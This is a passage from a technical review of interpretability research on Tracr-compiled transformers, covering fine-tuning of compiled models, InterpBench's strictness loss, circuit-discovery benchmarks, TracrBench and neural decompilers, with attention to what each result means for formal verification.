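One of the people who ran the test wrote in a comment that the construction works when T · (d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d the number of neurons per circuit and D the number of neurons per layer. At the sizes tested, with 4 neurons per circuit and 1,000 per layer, that allows fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold up to 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing. The theory may well hold for wide networks, but a small test case with a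 proven error bound would gain nothing from superposition under this construction. Another commenter announced a different construction that has no error, but only when exactly one circuit is active.

Bushnaq and Mendel hope that someone will build a version of Tracr on these ideas to produce more realistic test models. For verification, such a compiler could attach an error bound to each circuit it places. These bounds would have to hold at the model's actual width, but the published ones leave out constant factors.

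### Trained models with shared parts

Training is another way to get known circuits that share neurons. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers to run several known circuits through the same MLP, hoping this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Their method builds on *InterpBench* (2024), which trains ordinary weights to follow a chosen program.

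The four tasks are checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing adjacent duplicates from a string, and removing every token that has appeared before. A tag at the start of each input names the task. The circuits share MLPs but not attention heads.

During training, interchange interventions replace part of the model's activations with those from another input, and the model must then give the answer the known program would give after the same replacement. When tasks were combined, an intervention could swap the task tag, so that the bracket circuit received the letter "c", which has no meaning in its task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random tokens from the correct task's vocabulary.

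They did not test whether the neurons were polysemantic, and each task could have had its own neurons within the MLP. Even if the tasks share neurons, the tag makes only one task relevant at a time, which avoids interference between active circuits, the central difficulty in the constructions above. The known program assigns roles to whole MLPs and heads, not to directions inside them, so it could supply contracts only at that level. The evidence that these parts play their roles comes from sampled inputs and interventions, which do not bound the error on other inputs.

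Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted to use the models to test sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a network's activations into separate meaningful variables. They note that if the tool does not find the expected variables, either the tool has failed or the training did not produce the intended circuit. A compressed Tracr model makes these two cases easier to tell apart, because W records the direction of every variable. Before relying on W, someone must check that the model still uses the original codes, and `sort_unique` shows that high accuracy is not enough to establish this.

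## Fine-tuning a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues kept the compiled weights frozen when they compressed their models. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new data, can change every weight. The model's behaviour is preserved if it still gives the program's answers, its module boundaries if the same head or MLP layer still computes the same variable, and its proof if every contract and frame condition still holds for the new weights. The compressed `sort_unique` model preserved its behaviour but not its module boundaries or proof.

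### Teaching a counter to count another letter

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled two programs with Tracr and fine-tuned each model on a related task. One program counts the a's in a string, and the new task was to count the b's. The other finds the fifth largest letter, and the new task was to find the letter at a different rank. Both models have three blocks with one attention head each. Both programs use `selector_width`, so the compiled models contain the same kind of counting head and decoding MLP as `sort_unique`.

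A programmer could make either change by editing one line. The counter would use `tokens == "b"` instead of `tokens == "a"`. To find the seventh largest letter, the other program would look for a count of 6 instead of 4. In the compiled model, each edit would change one MLP layer and leave the contracts of all other modules unchanged.

Fine-tuning need not produce this edit. In some training strings, the number of b's equaled the number of a's plus a constant, so a model could keep counting a's and add the constant. Jain and colleagues varied the share of strings that allowed this shortcut from none to all. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. Each run took 10,000 steps with 96 strings per step.

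The input does not say which letter to count, so a model that learns the new task must stop giving the old answers. Low accuracy on the old task is what the training asked for, and it doesn't show whether the old counting head is still there. To find out, Jain and colleagues looked at the attention maps and used two further tools:

- Pruning sets a few weights to zero, choosing those whose removal should most reduce the error on the old task.
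- Reverse fine-tuning trains the model on the old task again. If the old skill returns quickly at a low learning rate, the model had probably kept most of it.

### When the counting head survived

The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned counters on test strings without the shortcut.

| Learning rate | Training strings with the shortcut | Correct count of a's | Correct count of b's |
|---|---|---|---|
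| 10⁻¹ | none | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 10⁻¹ | all | 35.8% | 0.7% |
| 10⁻² | none | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| 10⁻² | all | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻³ | none | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| 10⁻³ | all | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | none | 10.6% | 28.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | all | 10.6% | 0.2% |

Models trained only on strings with the shortcut looked successful when the test strings also had it, counting the b's correctly 94% to 100% of the time. Including a few strings without the shortcut in training was enough to stop the models relying on it. At a rate of 10⁻², the model reached 97.0% on ordinary strings when a fifth of its training strings lacked the shortcut, but only 39.3% when a tenth did.

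Without the shortcut, the effect of fine-tuning on the compiled head depended on the learning rate. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, the head kept reading the a's but never learned to read the b's, although the model's answers were mostly wrong on both tasks. At 10⁻², it read both letters. At 10⁻¹, training destroyed the compiled mechanism, and reverse fine-tuning at 10⁻³ did not restore it.

When every training string had the shortcut, the head kept attending to the a's, and a small change elsewhere turned their count into the new answer. Jain and colleagues call such a change a wrapper. In models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻² or 10⁻³, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. The pruned model still gave many different counts, so it was not just repeating one common answer.

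Jain and colleagues report that reverse fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ revived the old skill in models fine-tuned at 10⁻². But in the runs with a shortcut share of 20%, 50% or 60%, the models counted the a's correctly at most 54% of the time after reverse fine-tuning.

The rank-finding model was more fragile. At 10⁻⁴, its first block still counted, for each letter, how many others come before it in the order. Only the last block changed, and it now read a different rank. Accuracy was 91.1% when no training string had the shortcut. This is close to the edit a programmer would make. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻², fine-tuning distorted the counting, and accuracy fell to 28.5% and 52.6%. At 10⁻¹, accuracy was 99.3% even though the compiled counting was gone, so the model must have learned another way to do the task.

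### The same test on trained models

Jain and colleagues repeated the counting experiment on small transformers that had learned to count from data. A probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings through random choices, supplied the text. Special tokens at the start named the task and the letter, so one model could count both a's and b's. During the original training, b's were either rare or common among the counting questions. These are the results after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b's at a rate of 10⁻⁵, again on strings without the shortcut:

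| Share of b's in the original counting questions | Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Correct count of a's | Correct count of b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | all | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| 30% | none | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| 30% | all | 41.2% | 19.6% |

A model that already counted both letters well could keep both skills. In the other models, the old skill was often missing from the answers but still present internally. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one variable from the residual stream, could usually still find the number of a's. It did worse only in models that had rarely seen b's before being fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates tested. After fine-tuning at a low rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old accuracy. Reverse fine-tuning took 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been common and about 3,000 if they had been rare.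 A model that had learned to count b's first needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and did so only at the higher rate.

Even training a model to give wrong answers on the old task did not erase the count of a's from its residual stream. Language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, 44% to 88% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model whose original training included no twists.

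### Why compiled weights may resist training

The compiled head may have survived the lower learning rates simply because of how Tracr writes weights. Suppose a head outputs o = Σ w_i v_i, where softmax computes the weights w_i from the scores s_i. A small change in the score of position j changes the output at the rate

∂o/∂s_j = w_j (v_j − o)

Training uses this gradient to decide how to adjust the score. For a head that counts a's, which reads 1 from BOS and 0 from everything else, the string a a b gives:

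| Position | Score | Weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 100 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| a | 100 | 1/3 | −0.11 |
| a | 100 | 1/3 | −0.11 |
| b | 0 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | about −4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

To count b's, the model has to raise the score of the b by about 100. With a gradient this small, 10,000 steps at any of the four learning rates would leave the score unchanged. If the inverse temperature were 5 instead of 100, the gradient at the b would be about −0.0007, which is small but usable.

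The other positions have ordinary gradients, but the decoding MLP can block them. The compiler tries to put every possible input on a flat stretch between the MLP's ramps, where the slope is zero and no gradient passes back through the MLP to the head. If an error pushes the input onto a ramp, the slope jumps to the ramp's steepness, say 200. For a key weight multiplied by a query of 100, the gradient then goes from 0 to about 0.11 × 100 × 200 = 2,200, before the factor from the loss.

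Zeros in the weights can also prevent fine-tuning from changing a hidden unit. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v contributes v · max(0, u·x). The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to max(0, u·x). If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, and the weights stay at zero.

Jain and colleagues found that compiled models trained unstably, with spikes in the gradient that they attributed to the sparsity of the weights. They therefore added Gaussian noise, drawn from N(0, 0.001), to the compiled weights. They also used a plain optimiser with momentum, because the spikes were worse with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight.

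Noise lets idle units start learning and gives the flat stretches a slight slope, but it does little for the unselected positions. Even if 0.001 is the variance rather than the standard deviation, a typical noise value is about 0.03. Multiplied by 100, that changes a score by about 3, while the b's score is 100 lower than the selected position's.

On this account, the head can start reading b's only after some large steps have brought the scores closer together. This would explain why it learned to read them at a learning rate of 10⁻² but not at 10⁻³. But any network learns less from small steps, so the results do not settle whether the account is right. Compiling the same program with a lower inverse temperature and fine-tuning it at the same rates would test it directly. Saturation cannot fully explain why old skills persist, because the grammar-trained models kept theirs without any compiled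 weights.

### Inserting compiled algorithms into language models

Later work has mostly put compiled algorithms into existing models instead of training compiled ones further. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto trained GPT-2-large to imitate three Tracr models. One counts x's, one adds two numbers, and one checks whether each of three kinds of brackets balances, ignoring how the kinds are nested.

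Their loss has three equally weighted terms. One is the error on the task, and another keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones. The third compares the two models' internal states. A linear map turns GPT-2's residual stream after each layer into a vector h_mapped of the compiled model's size, and the loss is the average over the compiled layers of

1 − cos(h_mapped, h_compiled)

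During training they also replaced everything outside the mapped part of the stream with activations from another example, so the model had to get its answer from the compiled variables. This resembles the interchange intervention training used for some of the compiled models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

On familiar inputs the injected model was 99.9% accurate for brackets, 99.2% for counting and 95.0% for addition. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three. Unfamiliar inputs show whether the model had really acquired the program:

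| Test | Compiled program | Injected model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting x's, with every y replaced by z | correct | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting strings that contain only x's | correct | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Adding, with a carry through every digit | correct | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Brackets, with the last one missing | correct | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, with a fourth kind added | not supported | 99.1% | 84.3% |

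The counting program treats every token other than x alike, so replacing y with z should change nothing. The drop from 99.2% to 4.6% means that GPT-2 does not satisfy this contract. The bracket model did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it also handled a fourth kind of bracket, for which the compiled program has no rule, so it cannot be an exact copy of the program either.

Vergara-Browne and Soto could read the program's variables from the residual stream on familiar inputs. In the bracket task, adding noise to the directions that hold the answer hurt performance more than adding noise to random directions, which suggests that the model used them. They concede that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from the training data.

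In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah writes arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of two language models, one from IBM and one from Alibaba. The circuits get their own new dimensions, 1,140 in the IBM model in addition to its original 2,560. The weights between old and new dimensions are zero, so the two parts affect each other only through normalisation, which rescales them together, and the circuit is designed to cancel that effect. When Sah instead cleared existing dimensions to make room, the IBM model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,742.8.

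With separate dimensions, the IBM model's average score on 4,392 reasoning questions hardly changed, from 56.5% to 56.9%. Using 16-bit numbers, the circuits solved 99.17% of six-digit problems correctly in the IBM model and all of them in the Alibaba model. For the carries in multiplication, Sah derives an error below 0.15 in single precision, which is less than the 0.5 that could change a digit. The worst-case bound in the 16-bit format is 1.43, so the high accuracy there is not guaranteed. Sah notes that his scripts check constants and examples but are not a machine-checked proof.

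### What each experiment tested

| Experiment | Behaviour | Module boundaries | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Tracr models (Jain and colleagues) | tested; the new task replaced the old answers | tested with attention maps, pruning and reverse fine-tuning; the result depended on the learning rate | not tested |
| Grammar-trained models (Jain and colleagues) | tested; the old skill could survive if the model already had both | unknown from the start; probes tested only whether the count was still readable | not tested |
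| *Tracr-Injection* | tested; good on familiar inputs, uneven on others | tested for variables, not for the heads and MLPs that compute them | not tested |
| *A CPU Inside an LLM* | tested; nearly all answers correct | kept by construction | error bounds derived by hand, without further training |

A proof about the original weights does not apply to new ones until someone checks its conditions again. Even the noise that Jain and colleagues added would break some of those conditions. It replaces the exact zeros that the frame condition relies on, so a new proof would have to bound the effects those zeros had ruled out. Even before any training, noise of 0.001 on what the head in `frac_prevs` reads is about five times more than an exact answer for ten tokens allows.

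Rechecking takes little computation if the modules still perform the same functions after fine-tuning, because the verifier can recompute the same tables from the new weights. It takes even less if training changes only one module. For example, a developer who wanted the counter to count b's could train only the MLP layer that marks the a's. Only that layer's contract would need a new proof, with one check for each of the nine letters and one for BOS. But the training signal for this layer has to pass through the saturated counting head, where the gradient at the b's is close to zero, so it would be easier to change the program and compile it again.

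## Training ordinary weights to follow a known program

Fine-tuning a compiled model, which has unusual weights, risks destroying its known algorithm. *InterpBench* instead trains a new transformer until its parts behave like the parts of a Tracr program. The resulting network has dense weights, much like those of any trained model, and researchers still know which head or MLP layer does which job. This knowledge has weaker support than it would for a compiled model, because it comes from tests on sampled inputs.

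### Swapping activations between inputs

Training uses interchange interventions, as in Anders and Garriga-Alonso's models with shared MLPs. The network runs on one input, the base, while some of its activations are replaced with those from another input, the source. The network and the program must agree when the same replacement is made in both.

One program in the benchmark is the subtraction from Weiss and colleagues' bracket checker, the opening fraction minus the closing one. Suppose the base is ) ( and the source is ( ), and the intervention replaces only the opening fraction:

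| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening fraction on the base | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Closing fraction on the base | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Opening fraction on the source | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Answer after the replacement | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

No sequence of brackets gives 1/2 here, since after two brackets the difference can only be 1, 0 or −1. There would be no reason to expect 1/2 from a network that had only memorised the outputs for ordinary inputs. The test therefore depends on both the answer and how the network computes it.

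### The three losses

Before training, the researchers fix an alignment between the compiled model and the new network. They match each compiled layer to the layer with the same number, each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in that layer, and each compiled MLP to that layer's MLP. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while Tracr models usually have one or two, so some heads have no counterpart in the compiled model. These heads, and any MLPs without a counterpart, are the unaligned parts.

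Write P(b; V ← s) for the program's answer on base b when variable V takes its value from source s, and N for the network. Let A be the parts aligned with V, U an unaligned part and y the correct answer for b. For each pair of inputs, training reduces three losses:

- The interchange loss compares P(b; V ← s) with N(b; A ← s), for a randomly chosen V.
- The strictness loss compares y with N(b; U ← s), for a randomly chosen U.
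- The behaviour loss compares y with N(b), without any replacement.

An older method by Geiger and colleagues, interchange intervention training, has no strictness loss. To show what can go wrong without it, the *InterpBench* researchers imagine a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three parts, of which only one is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that the aligned part writes 3x + 2, the two unaligned parts write x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. With base 1 and source 5:

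| Part replaced | Sum | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + 1 − 1 | 5 | 5 |
| the aligned part | 17 + 1 − 1 | 17 | 17 |
| the part that writes x | 5 + 5 − 1 | 9 | 5 |

The older method tests only the first two rows, and the network passes both. The third row shows that an unaligned part still affects the output. In the terms of the earlier proofs, this violates a frame condition, and the strict method penalises it.

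Replacing one unaligned part at a time can miss a computation that several of them share. If three parts hold the same number and a later layer uses the median, no single replacement changes anything, but replacing two does. For the models they added later, the researchers revised the strictness loss to give each unaligned part a one-half chance of being replaced, so several change at once. They also combined the three losses into one update, which made training more stable.

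### The benchmark

*InterpBench* contains 86 models. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs from examples, and another 59 come from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024). The last model follows a hand-written circuit for a language task, which is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The circuit finds the repeated name, passes it on, and raises the probability of every other name. The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr programs and this language task.

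The researchers trained the 16 main models on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. They stopped when two scores had reached 100% on validation data. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of replacements in aligned parts after which the network's answer matches the program's. The second, the strict version, is the share of replacements in unaligned parts that leave the answer unchanged. The later models come close to 100% but don't always reach it. For example, the one that counts how often each token occurs scored 99.9% on the first and 99.6% on the second.

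### What removing parts did

The researchers then checked on test data how often changing a single part altered the output. Without the strictness loss, many unaligned parts had large effects. With it, replacing an unaligned part's activations with those from another input almost never changed the output. The results were less reassuring when the researchers set a part's output to zero or removed all the unaligned parts together. The table shows results for six of the 16 tasks. In the first two, whose outputs are fractions, an output counts as changed only if it moves by 0.05 or more.

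| Task | Outputs changed by swapping one unaligned part, at most | Outputs changed by zeroing one unaligned part, at most | Accuracy with all unaligned parts set to their means | Accuracy with all unaligned parts set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 9% | 43% | 0% | 13% |
| Difference of bracket fractions | 0% | 100% | 53% | 25% |
| Copying the input | 1% | 0% | 63% | 63% |
| Removing repeated neighbours | 0% | 7% | 83% | 53% |
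| Extracting unique tokens | 4% | 11% | 89% | 54% |
| Classifying emojis | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The strictness loss lets an unaligned part write a value, as long as it is the same on every input. For example, a head might add 0.3 on every input while a later layer subtracts 0.3. Swapping activations between inputs leaves the 0.3 in place, but zeroing the head removes it. In the bracket model, half of the unaligned parts changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed. In eight of the 16 models, zeroing unaligned parts had no effect. The researchers concede that the known circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many in the field consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into states that never occur in normal use.

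Constant outputs cannot explain the fourth column, because replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing. Either some unaligned parts vary with the input in ways that cancel out, or the mean was also taken over positions that hold different constants. For `frac_prevs`, 16% of the outputs moved by 0.25 or more, a large change for values that should lie between 0 and 1. The researchers attribute such drops to the size of the intervention and expect the same from any realistic model. But when the task was copying the input, no unaligned part mattered much alone, yet together they decided more than a third of the answers, so testing parts one at a time is not enough for a verifier.

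### Why no contract follows

A network that scores 100% on validation data may still fail on other inputs. The validation sets held 4,000 to 24,000 inputs. If a network passes n independent random tests, the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 24,000 tests this is 0.0125%, which would still allow about 130 failures among the 1,048,576 sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of four. This bound is optimistic because the researchers stopped training when the network passed these same tests, and it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. The researchers note that the strictness loss keeps unaligned parts constant on the task's own inputs but not necessarily on others.

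An error tolerance of 0.05 allows exact rounding only for sequences of up to three tokens, because fractions with denominators up to 4 can be as close as 1/12. The proof for the compiled `frac_prevs` bounded the error by 6 × 10⁻⁷.

A verifier could still use the alignment as a first guess at the modules. To turn the guess into contracts, the verifier would need to find out three things that the training leaves open:

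- the directions in which each aligned part writes its variable, and the code it uses
- how an aligned head does its job, since the losses constrain only its whole output and the work may lie in the attention pattern, in the values it copies, or in both
- a bound, over all inputs, on what the unaligned parts add together

The unaligned parts are hardest to bound when the input set is large, and a modular proof is worth the effort only for large input sets.

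### How realistic the networks are

The argument for using these models instead of compiled ones is that they more closely resemble ordinary networks. For `frac_prevs`, the researchers also trained a transformer in the usual way, on correct answers alone, and compared histograms of the three models' weights. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the Tracr model and the ordinary one, and 0.16 between the strictly trained model and the ordinary one.

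The researchers also compared the models' behaviour. They ran the same circuit-finding tool on all three kinds of model, set everything the tool rejected to its mean, and recorded the accuracy at different settings of the tool. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary model's accuracy was 0.80 for the strictly trained models and 0.57 for Tracr's. Models trained without the strictness loss reached 0.86, but the researchers consider the difference too small to draw a conclusion from.

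Both comparisons concern surface features, since a histogram ignores how the weights are arranged and similar responses to ablation do not show that ordinary training would find the same algorithm. Each model also performs only one small task, so it can store its few variables with little superposition. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the *InterpBench* tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand.

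### Scoring tools that look for circuits

If nobody knows the modules of a trained network, a tool has to propose them. Researchers had mostly judged such tools against circuits worked out by hand, which are a doubtful standard. *InterpBench* reports that in the published circuit for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, some parts outside the circuit affect the output more than some parts inside it. The paper's own models are a better standard, because the alignment fixes in advance which connections belong to the circuit.

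They compared five tools of three kinds:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) goes through the network from the output backwards. It cuts each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output barely changes.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches parts off, with a penalty for every part that stays on. A variant masks connections instead.
- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting every connection at once. A variant with integrated gradients averages them over several steps between two inputs, ten in this test.

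Each tool ranks the connections. A score of 1 means that the tool ranks every true connection above every false one, and guessing would give 0.5. The table compares ACDC with the other four tools on the 16 main models. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other tool, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
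|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, parts | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat the original form of subnetwork probing, which earlier comparisons on a handful of tasks had not shown. The researchers also call it significantly better than the variant for connections, but an effect size of 0.541 means almost no difference. The p-values also look odd. The test the researchers name treats the two sets of 16 scores as independent, and it would give a p-value of about 0.7 for that effect size. They may have used a version that compares the tools task by task. For the comparison with the original form, where the effect size is 0.742, the independent test gives about 0.02, so that result holds with either test.

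The researchers found very small gradients in their models, perhaps because training had continued until every answer was right. This could explain why plain attribution patching did so badly. The fine-tuning experiments suggested that compiled heads have the same problem in a stronger form. The problem also weakens Thurnherr and Scheurer's argument that any method able to interpret trained transformers should work on compiled ones too, because a method that relies on gradients may work on a trained network and fail on a saturated one.

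Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tried a cheaper approach on the same 17 tasks. Their tool, CircuitLasso, makes no interventions. It records activations and predicts each part's activation from those of earlier parts with as few terms as possible. The table gives the average number of connections by which the result differs from the known circuit:

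| Tool | Wrong connections per circuit | Time per task (s) | Share of errors that are missed connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 81% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 | 75% |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 | 72% |

Most errors are omissions. These are a serious fault in an explanation, because they leave out part of the mechanism, but in a proof they waste time and don't risk a false result. A verifier working from an incomplete circuit still has to bound the effect of everything outside it, so if a missing connection matters, the bound will be too large and the proof will fail. An unnecessary connection only gives the verifier more to check.

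### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Outside benchmarks, researchers have no known circuit to compare with, so they choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the whole network's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of equal size gets the higher score, using ten *InterpBench* models and four tasks in pretrained language models.

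The researchers began with the known circuit and made variants by replacing some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside it. They computed each variant's faithfulness on one set of inputs from its output probabilities. On a second set, they counted how often its answers agreed with the whole network's. The faithfulness score misranks a pair of circuits if it ranks the one that agrees with the network less often above the other.

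When the replacements came from other inputs, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs, depending on the *InterpBench* model. Many of these were near-ties, with a median loss of 0.52 percentage points in agreement, but 1,138 of the 4,787 lost at least five points. With zeros as replacements, the rate reached 70% on two of the models. The score also misranked pairs of circuits that discovery tools had produced. With replacements from other inputs, the rate ranged from 2.5% for attribution patching with integrated gradients to 16.2% for subnetwork probing on connections. It was higher on the language-model tasks, between 13.2% and 24.4%.

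Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements, which change the inputs to the remaining parts. They tested this by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made the score rank the better circuit first, on new inputs as well. Since they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, the result shows that signals outside the circuits can determine the ranking, but does not give a rule for correcting the score in advance.

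Even in the later group of models, trained with the revised strictness loss, the known circuit does not always reproduce the whole network's answers by itself. In ten of these models, with everything else replaced, the known circuits gave the same answer as the whole network 97.3% to 100% of the time. Circuits of the same size found by attribution patching with integrated gradients did at least as well on average on all ten tasks. For the model that reverses its input, they averaged 100%, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit. One likely reason is that a tool can keep a few useful connections from parts of the network not aligned with the program and drop unimportant ones from the parts that are.

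A misleading score makes a verifier waste effort on poor candidates, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because the contracts still have to hold for the weights.

### Many networks for one program

The training method can also produce many different networks that follow the same program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses this to test whether one can recognise a shared algorithm without describing it. The networks' task is to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the numbers first and two that look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 networks with different architectures and weights.

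The test takes two networks and creates another that uses the same algorithm as the first. It then checks whether the new network's internal representations are closer to those of the first network than to those of the second. If the test cannot distinguish the two original networks over many repetitions, the score is near 1 and they probably share an algorithm. Networks built from the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and sorting programs compared with counting programs scored 0.01.

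If two networks hold the same variables and differ only by a linear map, such as a rotation of the residual stream, a verifier might reuse work by translating one network's contracts into contracts for the other. Each translated contract would need a new check, because similar representations do not guarantee that it holds. The networks may also fail the specification, since the researchers promise only that every network is at least 96% accurate.

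### TracrBench

Known programs are scarce because RASP is hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer wanted to know whether language models could supply them. They chose 121 tasks, from simple changes to each element up to programs with 43 RASP operations, whose compiled transformers have as many as 2.7 million weights. A program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the same output as a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs.
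3. Tracr's own validator accepts it, which rules out some programs that Tracr would translate wrongly.
4. Tracr compiles it.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer kept 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested the models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo, with all 20 examples and five attempts per task, solved 57. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. It succeeded mostly on short programs, and scored 0.29 out of 1 when they weighted each task by its number of RASP operations. People wrote the missing programs by hand. These results are for models from early 2024 and are weak evidence of what current coding agents could do.

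A modular proof could replace the fifth check, using the Python function as a specification that does not come from the RASP code. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights are far sparser than trained ones.

### Reading the program back from the weights

Tracr can also produce training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to recover each program from the compiled weights. The decompiler receives each weight matrix as one long vector, labelled with the matrix's shape, position and function, and writes the program piece by piece.

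On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs compiled, 26% matched the original exactly, and 73% computed the same function. In one case the original applied abs(x) to a count, and the decompiler wrote an expression that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two give the same result here because a count is never negative.

Two properties of the data make the 73% figure less impressive. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. Many random programs evidently compute the same few functions, so a program that differs from the right one can easily be equivalent to it. About 5% of the sample were exact duplicates, so some test programs had probably occurred in training.

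Thurnherr and Riesen describe larger obstacles. Trained weights are dense and lack the clean patterns of Tracr's weights, and the decompiler is about 1,000 times larger than the networks it can decompile. They suggest training it on compressed Tracr models next. Other work, such as *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), extracts programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

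A decompiler that is right 73% of the time can still help a verifier. The verifier would check each proposed program against the weights, as in the proof of `sort_unique`, and reject the wrong ones.

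## How closely trained models resemble compiled ones

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler recovers programs that Tracr had compiled. A network trained in the ordinary way has no source program, and may not contain a program at all. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues looked for programs in such networks. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks, rewrote each one as a program, and then cut the program down until a person could read it.

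### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The models follow GPT-2's design, with one to four layers and one to four heads per layer. The target language is D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). Its selectors give each pair of positions a score, which can be any number, and softmax turns the scores into weights as in a real attention head. RASP's selectors contain only zeros and ones, so they could not reproduce a trained head exactly.

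The rewriting starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the one-hot codes for the token and the position. The residual stream begins as E · token + P · pos, where E and P are the learned embedding matrices. In an attention head, query and key are each a sum of a token term and a position term, so the score is a sum of four products. The rewriting turns each product into its own selector. The selector that compares tokens with tokens uses the table

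A = Eᵀ Qᵀ K E

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. This table has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, however many dimensions the residual stream has, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The head's output splits in the same way into an average of token codes and an average of position codes, which become two new variables. The next layer then works with all the variables so far.

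Layer normalisation gets in the way of this splitting. It subtracts the mean of the vector x and divides by the vector's own spread:

γ (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of its input, so the effect of each term depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor, which leaves γ′ (x − mean) + β. They fit the constants for each model and check whether the model still gives nearly the same answers with them. They prove that the D-RASP program computes the same function as the network if the assumption holds exactly. Tracr models have no layer normalisation, so a trained model that passes this check resembles a compiled one in that respect.

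The resulting programs can be very long. With four heads per layer, the first layer turns the 2 initial variables into 10, and giving each of these its own MLP function makes 20. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer compares every pair of the 2,000 variables before it, which takes 4 million selectors per head. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

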